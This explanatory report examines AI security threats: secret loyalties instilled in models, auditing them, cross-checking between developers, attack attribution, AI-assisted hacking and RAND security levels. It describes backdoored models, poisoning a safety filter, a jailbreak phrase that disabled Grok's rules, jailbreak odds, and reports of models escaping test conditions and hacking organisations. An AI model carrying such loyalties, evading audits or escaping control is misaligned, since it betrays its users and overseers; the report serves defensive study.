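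There may currently be no capable attackers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody has shown that tampering is feasible in practice, and researchers disagree about whether security measures will be enough to prevent it.

### Why a small pool can be more dangerous

A smaller pool does not necessarily mean less risk. Suppose there are n actors, each of whom has a probability p of attempting the attack in a given year and a probability s of succeeding if they try. Each then has a probability ps of succeeding that year. If the actors are independent, the chance that nobody succeeds is (1 − ps)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

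1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ.

The inputs in this table are invented to show how the formula works and do not estimate the real risk.

| Pool | Number of actors (n) | Chance that each tries in a year (p) | Chance of success for each attempt (s) | Chance of at least one success in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| Insiders | 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 9.5% |
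| States | 5 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 | 41% |

In this example, about 1,000 amateurs try every year, and almost certainly all fail. An insider tries about once every five years and has an even chance of succeeding. On average, one state tries each year, also with an even chance, so states are by far the most dangerous group even though they are the smallest pool.

The example also suggests that defenders gain more from making attacks harder than from facing one fewer attacker. If one of the five states lost interest, the risk from states would fall from 41 to 34 per cent. Security that halved every state's chance of success would lower the risk to 23 per cent.

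The formula assumes that the actors succeed or fail independently, which is often false. All five states might face the same defences, so a weakness that lets in one could let in the others. If there is an even chance that the defences stop everyone, and otherwise each state has a 20 per cent chance of success, each state's overall chance is still 10 per cent. The chance of at least one success falls from 41 per cent to about 34, but the chance that two or more states succeed rises from 8 per cent to 13.

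Attempts can also cluster. A report that one country was close to a decisive lead in AI might prompt several rivals to act in the same month. A published attack could inspire imitators, and a well-publicised arrest could deter others. States also recruit insiders, so adding the last two rows of the table would count some attacks twice.

### Testing for loyalty to named principals

Banerjee argues in his essay that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model picks up unwanted goals by accident during training. A secret loyalty has an attacker and a beneficiary, and most of his reasons depend on finding one or the other. He does not claim that the defence is easy, and he isn't confident that companies have the necessary monitoring.

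His most direct use for a short list is to test whether a model favours each person on it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also counts the existence of a specific principal as an advantage for defenders. An experiment in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* shows how much a name can help. The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an openly available model (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters), to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models did this in about 70 per cent of suitable test conversations, but in no more than 1 per cent when the researchers substituted another politician.

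The auditors used five fixed techniques, such as questioning the model directly or writing the first words of its answer, and tried each 30 times per model. Without the politician's name, they detected nothing, even when they knew which kind of user set off the behaviour. With the name, the detection rate was between 0 and 17 per cent, depending on the technique and the model. When the researchers mixed the poisoned examples with a much larger amount of ordinary data, the rate fell to between 0 and 3 per cent.

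These rates are low, but an auditor can try many times. If attempts were independent, a technique that worked 10 per cent of the time would have a 96 per cent chance of working at least once in 30 tries. At 3 per cent, the auditor would need about 100 tries for a similar chance. Repeated attempts therefore make knowing the name more useful, provided that the technique works at all and untrained models don't give the same answers. None of the untrained models failed these fixed tests. However, in longer automated audits that revealed both the politician and the kind of user, the smallest untrained model produced loyal-looking answers 70 per cent of the time. Auditors need to compare the answers with those for similar people, or with those of a model they trust.

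A bigger obstacle is that the auditor also has to guess the condition under which the loyalty appears. The researchers suggest testing every combination of principal and condition, with perhaps 20 automated conversations for each. With 1,000 conditions, that would take 40 million conversations for 2,000 principals, and 80 times fewer, or 500,000, for 25 principals. The researchers consider a search over even a moderately wide range too expensive. A frontier developer could probably afford 500,000 conversations, but the right condition might not be among the 1,000 tested, however short the list of principals.

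Attackers can also avoid the names that auditors are likely to test by having the model serve a shell company or minor political party that the real principal controls. A careful attacker would include training examples that teach the model to ignore other people, but a careless one might leave them out and get caught. When the researchers left them out, the model also favoured other politicians in 19 per cent of tests, mostly ones similar to the intended politician.

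The Qwen models were much smaller than frontier models, and the auditors could not examine their internal workings, which might have revealed more. But a frontier model is more likely to recognise an audit. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes this as a general problem with testing behaviour, and a model can still behave well during a test even if the auditors know whom it serves.

Banerjee also suggests that defenders could copy the attacker's method, create a loyal model themselves and study the traces. An attacker would want to check that the loyalty had taken hold, so there may be some way to detect it. He calls this a weak claim. Defenders would first have to guess the method, and knowing that the likely attackers are states and executives doesn't help much with that.

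### Checking one company's model with another's

One attacker is unlikely to compromise every AI company at once, so Banerjee proposes having models from different developers check each other's work. If Claude had a secret loyalty, for example, Gemini and GPT could flag its suspicious answers. He accepts that this would fail if one actor compromised all the companies. It would also fail if one company pulled far ahead of the others, which he thinks is more likely than not.

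Models from different companies are also less independent than they look. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that when two models on one leaderboard both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance for a question with three wrong answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models get more capable.

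*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested this on forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3. Asking all three models was therefore only slightly more informative than asking one.

These studies measured ordinary mistakes, and a shared tendency to misjudge elections would not give Gemini the same hidden loyalty as Claude. Similarity among models that haven't been subverted could even help, because a subverted one would stand out more. The danger is that a subverted coding model could plant a subtle bug of a kind the others usually miss, and their approval would then give false reassurance.

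Some kinds of tampering can also spread between companies. In a post written before the essay, Banerjee reports that Pliny the Liberator accidentally gave xAI's Grok 4 a backdoor. Grok had trained on posts from X full of Pliny's jailbreaks, and a short phrase containing his name made it drop its safety rules. Together with the DeepSeek case, this suggests that one person's public text has affected models from two competing companies. A backdoor is much simpler than a loyalty, but data contractors that serve several developers could also spread tampering between them.

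An attacker may target the checking system instead. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor into a safety filter, with little loss of performance elsewhere. The paper recommends that governments buy AI from several vendors and get their testing tools from a different source than the models they test. Cross-checking is still worth doing for important work, and it would be most reliable where a person or ordinary software could settle disagreements, such as when two models give different answers to a calculation.

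### Working out who did it

A short list of possible attackers is most obviously useful after an attack. If only 40 employees could have changed a dataset, investigators can interview all of them and compare what they say with the access logs. It is much riskier to infer from an attack's apparent sophistication that a government must have carried it out.

In February 1998, intruders broke into at least 11 US Defense Department computer systems. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre called the intrusions the most organised and systematic cyberattack the Pentagon had yet seen (National Security Archive, 2023). Suspicion soon fell on Iraq. The United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the region in a dispute over weapons inspections, and investigators had traced the intruders to Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq. Hamre warned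 President Clinton that the intrusions might be the first shots of a cyber war, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*.

The intruders were in fact two 16-year-olds in California, guided by an older teenager in Israel. They exploited a known flaw in the Solaris operating system. Investigators took about three weeks to identify them, and American airstrikes on Iraq were a real possibility during that time.

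The case, known as Solar Sunrise, doesn't refute the narrowing argument. The pool was large from the beginning, because anyone who could exploit a known flaw could have carried out the intrusions. The number of targets, the timing and the route through the Emirates impressed officials, but none of these proved that the intruders had a government's resources.

Even a genuinely sophisticated attack may not come from a state if other attackers are much more numerous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that states carry out 5 of every 100 intrusions. If 90 per cent of theirs look sophisticated and 10 per cent of everyone else's do, states will carry out 4.5 sophisticated-looking intrusions and others 9.5, so states will be responsible for only about a third of them.

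An attacker's style can mislead investigators too. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to imitate five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. The agents attacked a simulated business network and a simulated military network while other AI agents defended them. All ten attacks on the business network succeeded, and all ten on the military network failed. In the successful attacks, 55 to 80 per cent of the techniques the agents used appeared in the public profile of the group they imitated.

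The percentages show that a resemblance to a known Russian group is weak evidence of Russian involvement. They don't alone prove the researchers' conclusion that identifying attackers by their techniques no longer works. Real groups share many techniques, so an agent without such instructions might also have matched the profiles fairly well. Most of the researchers also work for a company that sells AI security tools.

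Governments have sources such as intercepted messages and informants, which provide better evidence than an attacker's style. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the US government generally succeeds in tracing major cyber operations and often identifies the specific group. It has more trouble proving its conclusion publicly without exposing its sources, so the accused state can deny involvement. An AI company investigating on its own would usually have neither kind of source.

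Tampering with a model leaves different evidence, and the developer holds most of it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that a developer can compare the weights with a clean copy and trace a behaviour back to particular training examples. A regulator without a copy of the model can show that it behaves harmfully, but can't tell whether the cause is the model or its input. The developer's methods also give indications rather than automatic proof. Even if they reveal the poisoned examples, investigators still have to find out who added them and for whom.

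If a model has a secret loyalty, its behaviour points to a beneficiary, but that clue could be false. Someone who wanted to discredit an American developer could make its model favour China, and investigators who already had China on their list of suspects might not consider anyone else.

If the attacker runs the company, they also control the evidence. Banerjee hopes to catch attackers through their instructions to AI systems, because human messages are much easier to monitor than everything an advanced AI does. But that requires logging that executives can't switch off. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends strict controls on access to training systems, including for executives. Someone outside the company would also need to keep a copy of the logs, or the same executive could control the investigation.

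### Would the threat of punishment work?

Banerjee expects each discovery to help prevent the next attack. A company that catches a researcher instilling a loyalty can dismiss that person, prosecutors can bring charges, and other AI companies can refuse to hire them. Misalignment has no such remedy, because retraining may produce the same problem again. He admits the argument is weaker for states, which can be hard to remove from a network and can't easily be prosecuted. A state that loses one agent can also recruit another.

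If the invented figures were roughly right, deterrence would be most valuable against states. A threat that halved states' willingness to attack would lower the chance of a successful attack from 41 to 23 per cent, a larger drop than eliminating all risk from insiders would produce. However, the states with the most capable hackers also tend to have the most ways to retaliate.

In late 2025 the Trump administration paused plans to sanction China over Salt Typhoon, a huge spying operation against telecommunications companies. Officials worried that sanctions would endanger a trade deal, according to a Financial Times report cited in Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025). The pause suggests that a government can put other interests ahead of punishing an attacker even when it knows whom to blame, though Washington could still have charged individual hackers or retaliated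 in secret.

The response to distillation has followed a similar course. A bill discussed in The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* would require the government to identify offenders and consider sanctions. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions for covert, industrial-scale copying would be "on the table". Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that month but got no concrete commitments. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese company on its main trade blacklist for distillation.

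Companies can also get around penalties aimed at named organisations. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* describes how OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The parent companies were on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military, but US export law did not stop their subsidiaries from buying the services. These sales were legal, unlike an attack through a front company, but they show that listing a company achieves little if the list leaves out its subsidiaries.

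Banerjee thinks victims tend to keep attacks secret. If they do, punishment can't deter anyone, other companies can't learn from the attacks, and potential attackers may conclude that nobody gets caught.

Gekker and colleagues found no clear commitment from the US government on how it would respond if a private company's AI were stolen or sabotaged. The experts they consulted placed a national deterrence strategy and better sharing of information about incidents among the ten most important priorities in AI security. Gekker and colleagues recommend a detailed, mostly classified plan and a shorter, vaguer public warning. They caution that naming particular AI systems as strategic assets could draw attention to their value and vulnerability. That risk is probably small for OpenAI and Anthropic, which every major intelligence service already knows about, but greater for an obscure supplier that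 both companies depend on.

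## Are AI tools and leaked methods widening the pool?

The pool of capable attackers can grow even if no more people want to attack. A method that one government kept secret can leak, a group with modest skills can find an easier way to the same target, or a tool can do work that used to require an expert.

### Flaws that "nobody but us" can exploit

An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can tell the maker, which protects everyone, or keep quiet and use the flaw against foreign targets. The NSA uses the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for cases where keeping quiet seems safe. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, explained the idea in 2013 with the example of a flaw that takes acres of supercomputers to exploit. The agency is betting that only it can carry out the attack, and if no adversary has the machines, leaving the flaw open carries little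 risk.

Dual_EC, a method of generating random numbers, seemed to fit the idea perfectly. The US standards agency NIST approved it in 2006. Encryption relies on random numbers that outsiders can't guess, and Dual_EC calculates them from two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. The points are related by

P = dQ,

where d is a whole number and the multiplication follows the curve's own arithmetic. No computer could work out d from P and Q in a reasonable time, but whoever chose the points could have picked d first. Anyone who knows d can predict the generator's future output from a short sample of it, and can then decrypt traffic that relies on those numbers. Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out in 2007. Reports in 2013, based on the Snowden documents, suggested that the NSA had deliberately created the weakness.

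Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, used Dual_EC in its firewalls with its own value of Q. In 2012 intruders altered Juniper's code to use a different Q, presumably one for which they knew the secret number d, so they did not need the secret number for Juniper's Q. By the time Juniper announced the discovery in December 2015, the intruders could have been reading its customers' encrypted traffic for more than three years. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in the investigation blamed a group linked to the Chinese government.

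The Juniper attack required expertise in cryptography and a way into the company's code, so it probably added only a few capable organisations to the pool. A leak in 2017 added far more. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in March. Nobody has publicly established how the group obtained the tool.

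Many organisations had not installed the fix by May, when ransomware called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, which did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate.

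North Korea and Russia already had skilled hackers, but EternalBlue saved them the work of finding the flaw and building a tool. It was just as available to criminals. An attack that only a leading state can carry out on an AI developer today could become common in the same way.

### Teenagers at Nvidia and Microsoft

Attackers often don't need advanced methods. Between late 2021 and late 2022, a loosely organised group called Lapsus$ broke into several well-known companies. Computing's *Teenage Lapsus$ hacker sentenced to indefinite hospital confinement* lists Microsoft among the victims, along with Nvidia, whose chips train most leading AI models.

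The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), an investigation by US officials and industry experts, put Lapsus$ at eight to ten known members, some of them juveniles, based mainly in Britain and Brazil. The Board found no evidence of government backing and no use of zero-days. The group relied mostly on stolen passwords, tricking employees, and gaining access through the target's suppliers. It also tried to recruit insiders through a public channel with tens of thousands of followers.

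LAPSUS$ leaked Nvidia's internal data in 2022, according to ITPro's *CISA urges organizations to adopt passwordless security in LAPSUS$ report*. Engadget's *Teen GTA 6 hacker sentenced to an indefinite hospitalization* reports that a 17-year-old was accused of helping to break into Nvidia and a British phone company and demanding $4 million. Microsoft said the intruders had compromised a single account with limited access, and that its security team interrupted them partway through.

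In December 2023 a British court gave the 17-year-old a youth rehabilitation order and sent an 18-year-old to hospital indefinitely. The City of London Police said both had worked from their bedrooms and the older one had continued hacking while on bail.

RAND defines a crime syndicate (OC3) as ten experienced professionals with $1 million. Lapsus$ had about that many people but probably much less experience and money. Its success suggests that similar groups could steal algorithmic insights, which are often accessible from an ordinary employee's account. It is weaker evidence that they could steal model weights, because nobody has shown that Lapsus$ reached anything guarded as closely as a careful developer guards weights. The Board also found that Lapsus$ failed against some organisations, and that those with several layers of defence were the most resilient.

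The case exposes a common mistake in estimating the size of a pool. Each additional requirement can only shrink the pool for one route, but most targets have several routes. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the pools for each route, the pool for the whole attack is

P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ,

which includes anyone who can manage at least one of them. A company might protect its weights with excellent encryption and still lose them because a help-desk worker resets an administrator's password for a stranger. The relevant pool would then include everyone who can fool the help desk.

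### AI against simulated networks

AI can now do some of the work of a skilled hacking team. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures this on simulated company networks. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which became the first model to take over one of these networks, The Last Ones, from start to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

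The Last Ones was small and weakly defended. AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI gave OpenAI's models a connection to the network but no login details, and told them to take administrative control of the research systems. AISI published the results on 1 December.

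| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that another run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. Both successful models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

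The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. The computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders, and an important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so they did not have to break in from outside.

Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, therefore cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It also doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. But the test network may have been more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models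 could break into some British companies' networks on their own. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. A bigger budget or a human helper might produce better results.

Results on real software and devices are more mixed. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company working with OpenAI, tested the model on 226 challenges with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system. It solved none in the most difficult category and had no success against fully hardened targets, which frontier developers would hope to be.

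Even so, these results make some of RAND's 2024 scores look out of date. RAND allows an amateur (OC1) a budget of $1,000, enough for five runs at $168 each. RAND's experts gave amateurs a less than 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a zero-day against an ordinary company. That estimate is probably too low for an amateur with unrestricted use of GPT-6 Astra, though few amateurs have such access.

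### The attack on HAWK

AI can also supply specialist knowledge. Digital signature schemes verify who produced a message or file, and HAWK is one designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

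The researcher who ran the project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography. Human input was mostly project management, such as advising the model on how to keep track of its ideas. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK.

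*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptographer's blog, Cryptography Engineering, points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied known tools more thoroughly than people had. This weakens the case for keeping "nobody but us" flaws secret. An agency that does so often assumes that others lack the specialists or the patience to find them, but AI can now supply some of that expertise and patience.

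The blog post argues that checking AI's results has become the bottleneck. Anthropic had the same problem with another attack, on a weakened version of the AES cipher. The model found it in a week, but two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it worked. Hackers often avoid this problem because they can see whether a break-in succeeds, but someone trying to instil a secret loyalty has no quick way to test whether it will survive months of further training.

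### How much could the pool grow?

AI mainly supplies skill, which can also lead to access when a model finds a way into a system. It does not supply a motive to steal a training recipe or the data centre needed to use one. Attacks that are rare because few people have the skill to carry them out could therefore become much more common, while attacks that require enormous computing power would change less.

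In the earlier invented example of 100,000 amateurs, the risk depends heavily on their skill. When each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of success, the risk of at least one success in a year was only 0.1 per cent. If AI raised each attempt's chance to one in 10,000, the yearly risk would be 9.5 per cent, the same as from insiders in that example. At one in 1,000, it would be 63 per cent, compared with 41 per cent from states, even though nearly every amateur would still fail.

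### Who gets the best tools first?

For now, employees of the companies that build powerful models have the best access to them. The model that attacked HAWK was still unreleased when Anthropic published the result. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back Astra in August 2026 because it had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. By OpenAI's definition, a model with "critical" abilities can, for example, find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

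Governments may also get early or less restricted access. AISI tested the Astra models without their safeguards, and *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that the NSA uses limited-release models to look for exploitable flaws. A new model may therefore first strengthen insiders and states, which are already in the pool, rather than bring in amateurs. This matters especially for secret loyalties, because researchers at frontier developers are the most likely to have the AI help that Banerjee thinks a lone attacker would need.

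Outsiders have to get past a released model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one answer from Astra. The safeguards are more of an obstacle than that figure suggests, at least for someone without much skill, because a real intrusion needs many answers and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

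Defenders benefit from AI too. In August OpenAI began offering vetted security teams a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer requests. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, the NCSC's Paul Chichester says the British government is finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. The HAWK attack also helped defenders, because it exposed a weakness in the scheme before anyone relied on it.

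However, finding a flaw does little to protect defenders until they install a fix, and WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft released one. Haigh now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days. If they take weeks, AI may help their attackers more than it helps them.

### How quickly do open models catch up?

A developer's restrictions protect others only until someone releases a comparable open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Users can remove such a model's safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor its use. Security researchers already use these models to find flaws, according to Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

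AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, was released in June 2026. It performed about as well as leading closed models from February 2026 on short hacking tasks, and about as well as a leading closed model from November 2025 on simulated networks.

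The open models were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's comparable models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

A gap of a few months can still be significant when models improve quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months behind could manage tasks only about 36 to 55 per cent as long as the leader's. But if open models have improved since last winter, a defender who was safe from the best closed model then may not be safe from an open model this summer.

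Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. That is plausible if the gap between open and closed models stays about the same, but AISI cautions that it can't predict from its measurements whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in 2026. A later assessment listed by AISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models.

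Distillation could shorten the time other attackers need to match a powerful model's hacking abilities. Someone who stole the model's weights would get those abilities at once and could publish the weights for others to use. A developer that keeps such a model for its own use is therefore taking much the same risk as the NSA took with EternalBlue, an exploit it kept secret until it leaked.

### Can an AI system be the insider?

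Companies increasingly give AI agents access to internal documents, code and networks, so an agent can have much the same reach as an employee. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They argue that the definition works equally well if "entity" replaces "person". The US government definition that Pistillo and colleagues use includes unwitting harm, so an organisation can treat a model as an insider risk without deciding whether it has intentions.

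An AI insider could have a secret loyalty instilled by an attacker, be controlled by an outsider through prompt injection, or be misaligned and working for nobody. Prompt injection is especially important for the size of the pool, because an outsider who fools an agent can use its access without bribing an employee. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test conditions, reached the internet and hacked various organisations on their own, according to UKTN's *NCSC concerned over 'unsanctioned actions' of frontier AI models* (2026).

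Personnel security, the established practice of managing human insiders, offers some guidance for managing AI models. Martin and Mercer distinguish measures taken before an organisation trusts someone, such as vetting, from those taken afterwards, such as monitoring. For AI, Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in conditions that resemble their actual work, monitoring them continuously and limiting the harm they could do if they evade the tests and monitoring. Pistillo and colleagues also found that most US insider-risk rules refer to people or personnel and may not cover AI. Models already run on classified military networks, and the Pentagon's AI platform has more than 1.3 million users.

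Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. An organisation can test a model thousands of times, record everything it does and withdraw its access in seconds, which it can't do with an engineer. But it can't deter a model with the threat of prison, and a model's good behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to its behaviour once deployed.

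Copies of a model also share its faults. Colleagues might notice one disloyal employee among 2,000, but if a company uses 2,000 copies of a disloyal model, all of them may be disloyal, including those that check the others' work.

Martin and Mercer predict that AI insiders will be harder to detect than human ones. That may prove true of a model that can recognise tests and hide its reasoning, but Martin and Mercer acknowledge that few real cases have come to light. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted still treated the problem as urgent. They ranked rules for what AI agents may access third in importance among AI security priorities, and research into how an AI system might attack the computers it runs on fifth for cost-effectiveness.

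## Which attackers can AI companies keep out today?

The usual scale for judging an AI company's defences comes from RAND's 2024 study of the theft of model weights. It has five security levels, one for each of the study's five classes of attacking operation, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
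| SL2 | Most lone professionals, and groups making untargeted attacks (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Far fewer people with access to weights, joint approval of sensitive actions, sweeps for hidden devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by states (OC4) | Isolated storage for weights, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, occasional tests of employees' integrity |
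| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by leading states (OC5) | No connection to outside networks, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret US intelligence |

SL3 is the first security level that covers insiders. RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2, whose defences are designed largely to stop outsiders.

RAND defines its first four security levels by the attacks a system "can likely thwart". For the highest level, SL5, it says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations, so a company that reached SL5 still could not be sure of keeping a leading state out.

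Higher levels also need more independent layers of security (two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5) because a state may have many zero-days in reserve. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer, it would get through two layers 25 per cent of the time, four about 6 per cent and eight about 0.4 per cent. Real layers are rarely that independent, since one corrupt administrator might be able to switch off several.

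RAND did not intend the 2024 levels as a complete standard. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, which RAND published on 25 August 2026, provides one for the third level. It contains 262 security controls to address 31 highly feasible methods of attack. RAND adapted the controls from a catalogue by the US standards agency NIST and designed them so that a company could introduce them gradually within six to 12 months. A company that started on the day of publication would finish between February and August 2027.

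### How work changes between SL3 and SL5

At SL3, researchers could still work in a fairly ordinary office. They would use the model through software that makes the weights hard to copy, and they would know that someone monitors what they do with it.

SL4 is more intrusive. Staff can't bring their own devices near the weights, and their work computers run only approved programs. The company vets its investors as well as its employees. It also uses confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is working on it, so someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read the weights.

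In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, written with security staff from frontier developers, describes what SL5 might look like by 2028 or 2029. An AI company would do its research on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the most sensitive weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where computers would run only code that the company has tested and signed. The buildings would follow US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with shielding to stop signals from leaking out and double-doored entrances that admit one person at a time.

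The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Staff in the highest levels and their referees go through verified interviews. Only people at the top level may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and they must do so in pairs. They also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company.

Model training might have to change too. A connection narrow enough to prevent anyone from sending weights out of an enclave would also prevent the company from training one model across several sites in the usual way. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that staff could carry encrypted drives between sites once a day. Current chips also lack some of the protection SL5 needs. Chipmakers need years to design it in, so a company that wants SL5 by 2028 has to ask for it well in advance.

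Algorithmic insights are harder to protect than weights, so securing them at this level restricts researchers' daily lives more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include limits on researchers' travel and communication in the measures for their two highest levels. They say a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its algorithmic insights.

OpenAI has already adopted some of these practices. According to a Financial Times report carried by Babel, it began "information tenting" in the summer of 2024. Employees developing the o1 model, code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in shared offices. OpenAI also moved much of its technology to offline systems, put fingerprint scanners on some doors and blocked unapproved internet connections. Former employees' complaints about how much employees could see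 suggest that OpenAI applied such rules unevenly.

### Just below level three

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah, the report cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it.

ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) summarises replies from Anthropic and OpenAI, in which neither company disputed the rating. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats needed more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that required government and industry to cooperate. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used multiple layers of protection, including AI tools.

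Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, has studied both companies' security. According to The Free Press Journal, she told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well below what they would need against China.

The rating is believable despite the anonymous sources, because other evidence agrees with it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written earlier in 2026, also put frontier developers at roughly SL3. Anthropic made a similar admission in a risk report in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, says an appendix describes protection against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and states that use new chains of zero-days. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, including itself, could currently stop those attackers.

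On this evidence, both companies can probably keep amateurs and most lone professionals away from their weights. Crime syndicates and ordinary insiders are borderline, since a company just below SL3 has not quite met the standard for stopping them. A capable state that made a serious effort would probably get in.

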